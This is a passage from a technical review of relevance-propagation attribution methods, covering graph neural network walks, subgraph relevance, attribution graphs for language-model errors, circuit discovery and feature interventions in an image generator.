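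The z+ limits concern the size of the attributions, while rank-1 convergence concerns their direction. The maps (1, 0) and (0, 1) both respect the limits, although they put all the relevance on different inputs. If every layer's attribution matrix were the identity, the limits would hold and the map would still depend fully on the starting class. Conversely, multiplying $A$ by 10 would make the entries of the five-layer product 100,000 times larger without changing how closely its columns align.

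The randomisation tests mostly measure a heatmap's direction. Sixt and colleagues treat its scale as irrelevant because users normalise heatmaps for display, and Binder, Weber and colleagues normalised their maps before computing SSIM. The limits in the 2025 paper therefore can't explain an unchanged pattern, and the paper states that its theory doesn't cover maps rescaled to length 1.

The effect of depth also distinguishes the two explanations. For β = 1, the limits permit a range that grows exponentially with the number of layers. Yet Sixt and colleagues found that LRP-α2β1, which has β = 1, still converged on both deep networks.

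Non-negative shares that sum to 1 make maps more stable but less able to distinguish classes, so a user may have to choose between the two properties. The z+ rule had the most consistent advantage in the stability measurements and was also among the fastest to converge. The lifted LRP-γ rule from 2026 raises γ for some units, which brings them closer to the z+ rule. Its maps may therefore also lose information about the class, and the cosine-similarity test could measure how much.

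## What do single paths and partial products show?

For the inputs (1, 2), the small network outputs 5, and LRP-0 gives $x_1$ a relevance of 0 because the two paths from $x_1$ carry +2 and −2, which cancel in the final sum. A program can keep these two values separate by skipping part of that sum.

### Masks in the matrix product

Stopping the product early, at $5M_2$, gives the hidden units' relevances, 6 and −1. To follow the paths further down, one can insert a diagonal matrix $P$ that has a 1 for every hidden unit to keep and a 0 for the others:

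$$R=5\,M_1\,P\,M_2 .$$

Keeping only the first hidden unit gives (2, 4), and keeping only the second gives (−2, 1). They sum to the full attribution, (0, 5). In a deeper network, a mask that keeps one unit in each hidden layer isolates the paths through those units, and a mask that keeps several units sums the contributions of all the paths through them.

In code, the mask replaces the hidden values $h$ with $Ph+\mathrm{sg}\big((I-P)h\big)$, where $\mathrm{sg}$ stops the gradient. The output stays the same, but derivatives pass only through the units that $P$ keeps. Each new mask needs another backward pass.

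### Walks through a graph

A path between unnamed hidden units means little to most users, but a path in a graph neural network can run between nodes they recognise, such as the atoms of a molecule or the words of a sentence. The network stores a vector for each node. Each layer computes a node's new vector from its current vector and those of its neighbours, weighted by the strength $\lambda$ of the connecting edges. A walk is a sequence of nodes, one for each layer, that follows these edges and may stay at the same node from one layer to the next.

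*Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) introduced GNN-LRP, which assigns a relevance to every walk through the graph. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues object that users can't tell from a single node's score whether the node matters by itself or because of its connections.

For a common type of graph network, value $j$ of node $J$ receives the following relevance from node $K$ in the layer above:

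$$R_{jK\dots}=\sum_{k\in K}\frac{\lambda_{JK}\,h_j\hat w_{jk}}{\sum_{J'}\sum_{j'\in J'}\lambda_{J'K}\,h_{j'}\hat w_{j'k}}\,R_{k\dots},\qquad \hat w=w+\gamma w^+ .$$

The fraction is an ordinary LRP-γ share. The only difference from standard LRP is that the outer sum covers the values of one node, $K$, instead of all nodes. This is the same as applying a mask that keeps one node in each layer.

The theoretical argument for walks starts from the edges. The same graph enters every layer, so in a network with $T$ layers and no biases, doubling all edge strengths multiplies the output by $2^T$. By Euler's theorem, the gradient×input scores of the edges therefore add up to $T$ times the output. Schnake and colleagues instead use a Taylor expansion of order $T$ and prove that its terms add up to the output exactly. Each term belongs to a collection of $T$ edges and is divided further among walks,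 which specify the order of those edges.

To test the scores, they started from an empty graph and added nodes in the order that should raise the output fastest according to each explanation. The table shows the average output during this process, so higher is better. It covers three networks for artificial graphs, one for sentence sentiment, and VGG-16, which they treated as a graph network on a 14×14 grid of positions.

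| Network | Nodes, gradient×input | Nodes, LRP | Walks, gradient×input | Walks, LRP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, GCN | 2.00 | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.72 | 0.75 |
| Artificial, GIN | 2.96 | 3.60 | 3.23 | 3.92 | 1.39 |
| Artificial, spectral | −0.87 | 1.39 | 0.87 | 2.29 | 0.04 |
| Sentiment | 19.34 | 19.58 | 19.95 | 20.05 | 15.27 |
| VGG-16 | 9.46 | 13.18 | 12.03 | 14.04 | 7.90 |

On VGG-16, most of the gain comes from the LRP rule. Switching from gradient×input to LRP raises the node score by 3.72, and switching from nodes to walks then adds only 0.86. For sentiment, the walks matter more than the rule, probably because a word's meaning depends on its neighbours. Schnake and colleagues call GNN-LRP the best method throughout, but GNNExplainer scored slightly higher on this sentiment test, at 20.23. GNNExplainer searches for the most important edges by optimisation.

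The walks also show how a network combines its evidence. When "didn't" came before "like" in a sentence, a model that treats words separately still counted "like" as positive, while the graph network recognised the combination. For a photograph that VGG-16 classified as a dumbbell, the walks in its third and fourth blocks stayed on the dumbbell and on the arm holding it. In the fifth block, walks from both converged near the wrist. A pixel heatmap could show that the arm mattered, but not where the network combined it with the dumbbell.

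### Summing inside a subgraph

GNN-LRP needs one backward pass per walk, and the number of walks grows exponentially with depth. Users often want only the total relevance of a group of nodes $S$, such as a chemical group in a molecule. Schnake and colleagues define this total as the sum over all walks that stay within $S$.

Xiong and colleagues showed in 2022 how to compute it without listing the walks. Let $\mathbf T^l_{JK}$ be the block of the attribution matrix that passes relevance from node $K$ in layer $l+1$ to node $J$ in layer $l$. Their recursion is

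$$r^{(l)}_J=\sum_{K\in S}\mathbf T^l_{JK}\,r^{(l+1)}_K ,$$

which is ordinary LRP with the sum restricted to $S$. Adding up the result over the nodes of $S$ in the input layer gives the subgraph's relevance. With a mask $P$ that keeps the nodes of $S$, this is

$$R_S=\mathbf 1^\top P\,M_1\,P\,M_2\,P\cdots M_n\,P\,q .$$

For $L$ layers and $|S|$ nodes, the amount of computation falls from order $|S|^L$ to order $L|S|^2$. Xiong and colleagues measured the computation time for five-node subgraphs on a processor with 8 GB of memory.

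| Dataset and depth | Listing all walks | Restricted sums |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial graphs, 3 layers | 224 ms | 4.2 ms |
| Artificial graphs, 5 layers | 6.1 s | 6.4 ms |
| Artificial graphs, 7 layers | 142 s | 9.8 ms |
| Film reviews, 3 layers | 316 s | 30 ms |
| Reddit threads, 5 layers | failed | 195 ms |

The scores of a subgraph and of the remaining nodes usually don't add up to the total relevance. Suppose a graph has two nodes with one value each, and both layers have the matrix $A$ from the rank-1 example, with columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). If the relevance starts as (0.5, 0.5), the walk that stays at node 1 gets 0.245 and the walk that stays at node 2 gets 0.18. The other 0.575 belongs to walks that visit both nodes.

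Xiong and colleagues therefore also propose a version that counts walks which partly leave $S$, multiplying each walk's relevance by a factor $\alpha$ for every position outside $S$. With $\alpha=0.5$, node 1 in the example gets 0.465. An $\alpha$ near 0 worked best on artificial graphs where the nodes outside a known pattern were random, but other values often ranked the nodes better for molecules and film reviews. The method beat its competitors in six of eight comparisons, but this assumes that the user has found the best $\alpha$ for each method.

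To find the strongest walks, one can replace the sums with maxima. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses this idea to find the $K$ most relevant walks between individual neurons in polynomial time. Its fast search for walks between nodes, where each step involves several neurons, is only approximate. Both searches work on any feed-forward network.

### Attribution graphs for language-model failures

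In a language model, the nodes can be the hidden states, the vectors that the model stores for each token after each layer. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) connects these nodes into an attribution graph to study why a model wrote a wrong token. It uses AttnLRP to explain the difference between that token's score and the score of a better alternative.

One backward pass gives the relevance of every hidden state, but it doesn't show how much relevance passed between any two of them. Let $h_i$ be the hidden state of token $i$ in one layer, $k_j$ that of token $j$ in the next, and $d_j$ the modified derivative of the score difference with respect to $k_j$. The edge between them is gradient×input with $d_j$ as a constant:

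$$E_{ij}=h_i\cdot\widetilde\nabla_{h_i}\big(\mathrm{sg}(d_j)\cdot k_j\big),$$

where $\widetilde\nabla$ is the gradient with LRP's changed derivatives. Adding up the edges from $h_i$ over all $j$ gives the relevance of $h_i$ again.

Each $k_j$ needs its own backward pass, so $n$ hidden states need $n$ passes. Tan and colleagues put $B$ of these targets into one batch, which reduces the passes to $n/B$, rounded up. For a prompt of 12,374 tokens, the average in one of their benchmarks, a batch of 64 would reduce the passes for one layer from 12,374 to 194. The total arithmetic stays about the same, but a GPU can process the batch in parallel if it has enough memory. Tan and colleagues also discard hidden states with very little relevance and remove weak edges.

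They collected 926 failures of small Qwen3 models on instruction following, agent tasks, mathematics and programming. Only about a fifth were suitable for analysis, because each failure needed a single token where the answer went wrong and an alternative token that put it back on track. This excludes errors that build up over many steps.

For most cases outside mathematics, a heatmap over the input was enough to suggest a cause. The most common pattern was too little relevance on an important token. One model was instructed to avoid commas, but the word "commas" in that instruction did not count against writing one, whereas it did in the larger Qwen3-4B. Two authors checked these judgements, which still depend on a person deciding which tokens ought to matter.

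The graph helped in a case where the heatmap did not. The model had to repeat a request and then begin its answer with two angle brackets. It repeated the request correctly but then wrote "First", a word from the instructions. In the heatmap, the bracket tokens had strong negative relevance, so the model had not ignored them. In the graph, the relevance of the bracket token rose from 6.72 to 14.0 in absolute value at layer 16, which put it ahead of "First". Later layers added more for "First", which ended ahead by 5.25.

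The graph left many of the mathematics failures unexplained. For example, one model wrote that $(1.0175)^{20}$ is about 1.4, then produced the digit 0 where the correct digit was 1. Tan and colleagues suspect that such errors require tracing individual neurons, because their graph adds up all the values in a hidden state.

They also applied the heatmaps to larger models and found more negative relevance in the cases that those models corrected. They take this as evidence of genuine improvement. But LRP divides up the score difference, which is negative when a model corrects the error, so the increase in negative relevance is partly a consequence of the correction. Their masking test is better evidence that the heatmaps identify influential tokens, because hiding about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough, on average, to stop the model from choosing the wrong token.

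### Finding the components that matter

Researchers also use modified derivatives to search for circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a particular task. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its components, according to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), so testing each one separately takes a lot of compute. Edge attribution patching estimates all their effects with two forward passes and one backward pass, using ordinary gradients. The paper recommends judging such a circuit by whether the model still behaves the same after everything outside the circuit has been removed, rather than by its overlap with a circuit that people found by hand.

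RelP, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' version of attribution patching, uses LRP's modified derivatives and needs the same number of passes. The table shows how well RelP's estimates and those from ordinary gradients each correlate with the measured effects on the group's name-completion task, for five of the eight models.

| Model | Feed-forward: gradient | Feed-forward: RelP | Attention: gradient | Attention: RelP | Residual stream: gradient | Residual stream: RelP |
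|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across all eight models, with the attention outputs of GPT-2 small as the only exception. RelP used no special rule for attention in these tests, so the improvement on GPT-2 and Pythia comes only from the identity rule and the constant divisor in the normalisation layers. The estimates for Qwen2-7B, the largest model, were much weaker. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the estimates are the right size, since doubling them all would leave the correlation unchanged.

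Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then built circuits for matching verbs to singular or plural subjects in Pythia-70M. They measured how much of the model's performance a circuit $C$ retains when average activations replace everything else:

$$\frac{\mathcal L(C)-\mathcal L(\varnothing)}{\mathcal L(\text{model})-\mathcal L(\varnothing)} ,$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the performance score and $\varnothing$ stands for replacing the whole model in this way. RelP's circuits scored about as well as those from integrated gradients, which needed ten steps along its path for each estimate. About 100 features from sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a small number of active features, accounted for most of the performance. With individual neurons, it took about 1,500 to account for half.

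Modified derivatives have a less consistent advantage over ordinary gradients for steering a model towards a task. Before their optimisation starts, Ernst and colleagues score each neuron by multiplying its modified derivative by its average change in activation between prompts with and without worked examples of the task. They tested two groups of tasks on three models, using either 64 neurons or a few thousand.

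In these 12 conditions, selection with ordinary gradients alone gave an average accuracy of 0.72. Changing the derivatives raised the average to 0.76 but lowered accuracy in five conditions. Adding the optimisation raised the average to 0.93 and improved accuracy in every condition. Ernst and colleagues say that both steps contribute consistently, but their results support this only for the optimisation.

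### DifFRACT's linearised model

Another way to make edge scores reliable is to replace the model's nonlinear parts before computing the scores. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) do this in *DifFRACT* for FLUX.1[schnell], which generates images from text in four denoising steps. They train transcoders, wide networks with few units active at a time, to imitate the feed-forward blocks. Each unit is a feature, such as one that responds to cats.

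For a given prompt and step, they hold the attention weights and the normalisation layers' divisors constant, as CP-LRP does, and add each transcoder's error back as a constant. The replacement then gives the same result as the original. As long as the same features stay active, it is also linear apart from a constant.

The edge from an earlier feature to a target feature is the earlier feature's activation times the derivative of the target's pre-activation with respect to that activation. Because the replacement is linear, the edges from features, transcoder errors and the model's inputs add up exactly to the target's pre-activation minus a constant. The backward pass stops at each transcoder feature, so continuing from there takes another pass. One graph takes up to 1,000 passes, about 40 minutes on an H100 GPU.

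After pruning, features account for only 46% of the total for targets in the image part of the network, and transcoder errors and cut-off branches account for another 30%. For targets in the text part, features account for 84%.

The graphs show that the text dominates at first and the partly formed image later. Over the four steps, the text's share of the attribution fell from 89.9% to 5.4%. Consistent with this, suppressing the text features for a cat in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing them in the last two removed it from none.

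Mazur and colleagues also tested whether the graph helps in choosing which features to intervene on. In one example, the model tends to draw a red stop sign when asked for a white one. They suppressed the feature for red together with three others, which they chose by different methods, and a person judged the images without knowing which method had been used.

| Choice of the other three features | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
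|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature alone | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Features often active together with red | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Features from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The 5.4-point difference between the last two rows is not statistically significant, so the graph's main benefit was that it damaged fewer objects. This test compares ways of choosing features, so it doesn't show how much the constant attention weights and divisors improve on ordinary gradients.

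### What happens when an edge is cut

An edge score is a share of an output that the network has already computed, so it doesn't account for how an intervention can change which units are active. In the small network, the path from $x_1$ through the second hidden unit has a relevance of −2, but removing the connection from $x_1$ to that unit raises the output by 1 rather than 2. The hidden unit reaches zero when the value of $x_1$ on that connection is halfway from 1 to 0, and the ReLU prevents any further change.

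The effect of removing one connection can also depend on whether another is present. Removing only the connection from $x_2$ to the same hidden unit lowers the output by 1. The two separate effects add up to zero, but removing both connections raises the output by 1. The neurons that Ernst and colleagues changed in Llama 3.2 interacted in a similar way, even across layers.

DifFRACT gives an example with a larger model. In its graphs, a feature that responds to the word "dog" has many negative edges to cat features. Reversing this feature on prompts for a dog produced no cats in 36 images. Suppressing the dog features removed the dog in 29 of 36 images but produced a cat in only one. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 36.1% of images. The combined test also used weaker settings, so it doesn't isolate the effect of adding the second change.

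These interventions multiplied activations by factors such as −60, which can easily change the attention weights that are held constant in the graph. Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs show where attention carries information but not why the model attends there. If an intervention works by redirecting attention, no edge in the graph represents that effect.
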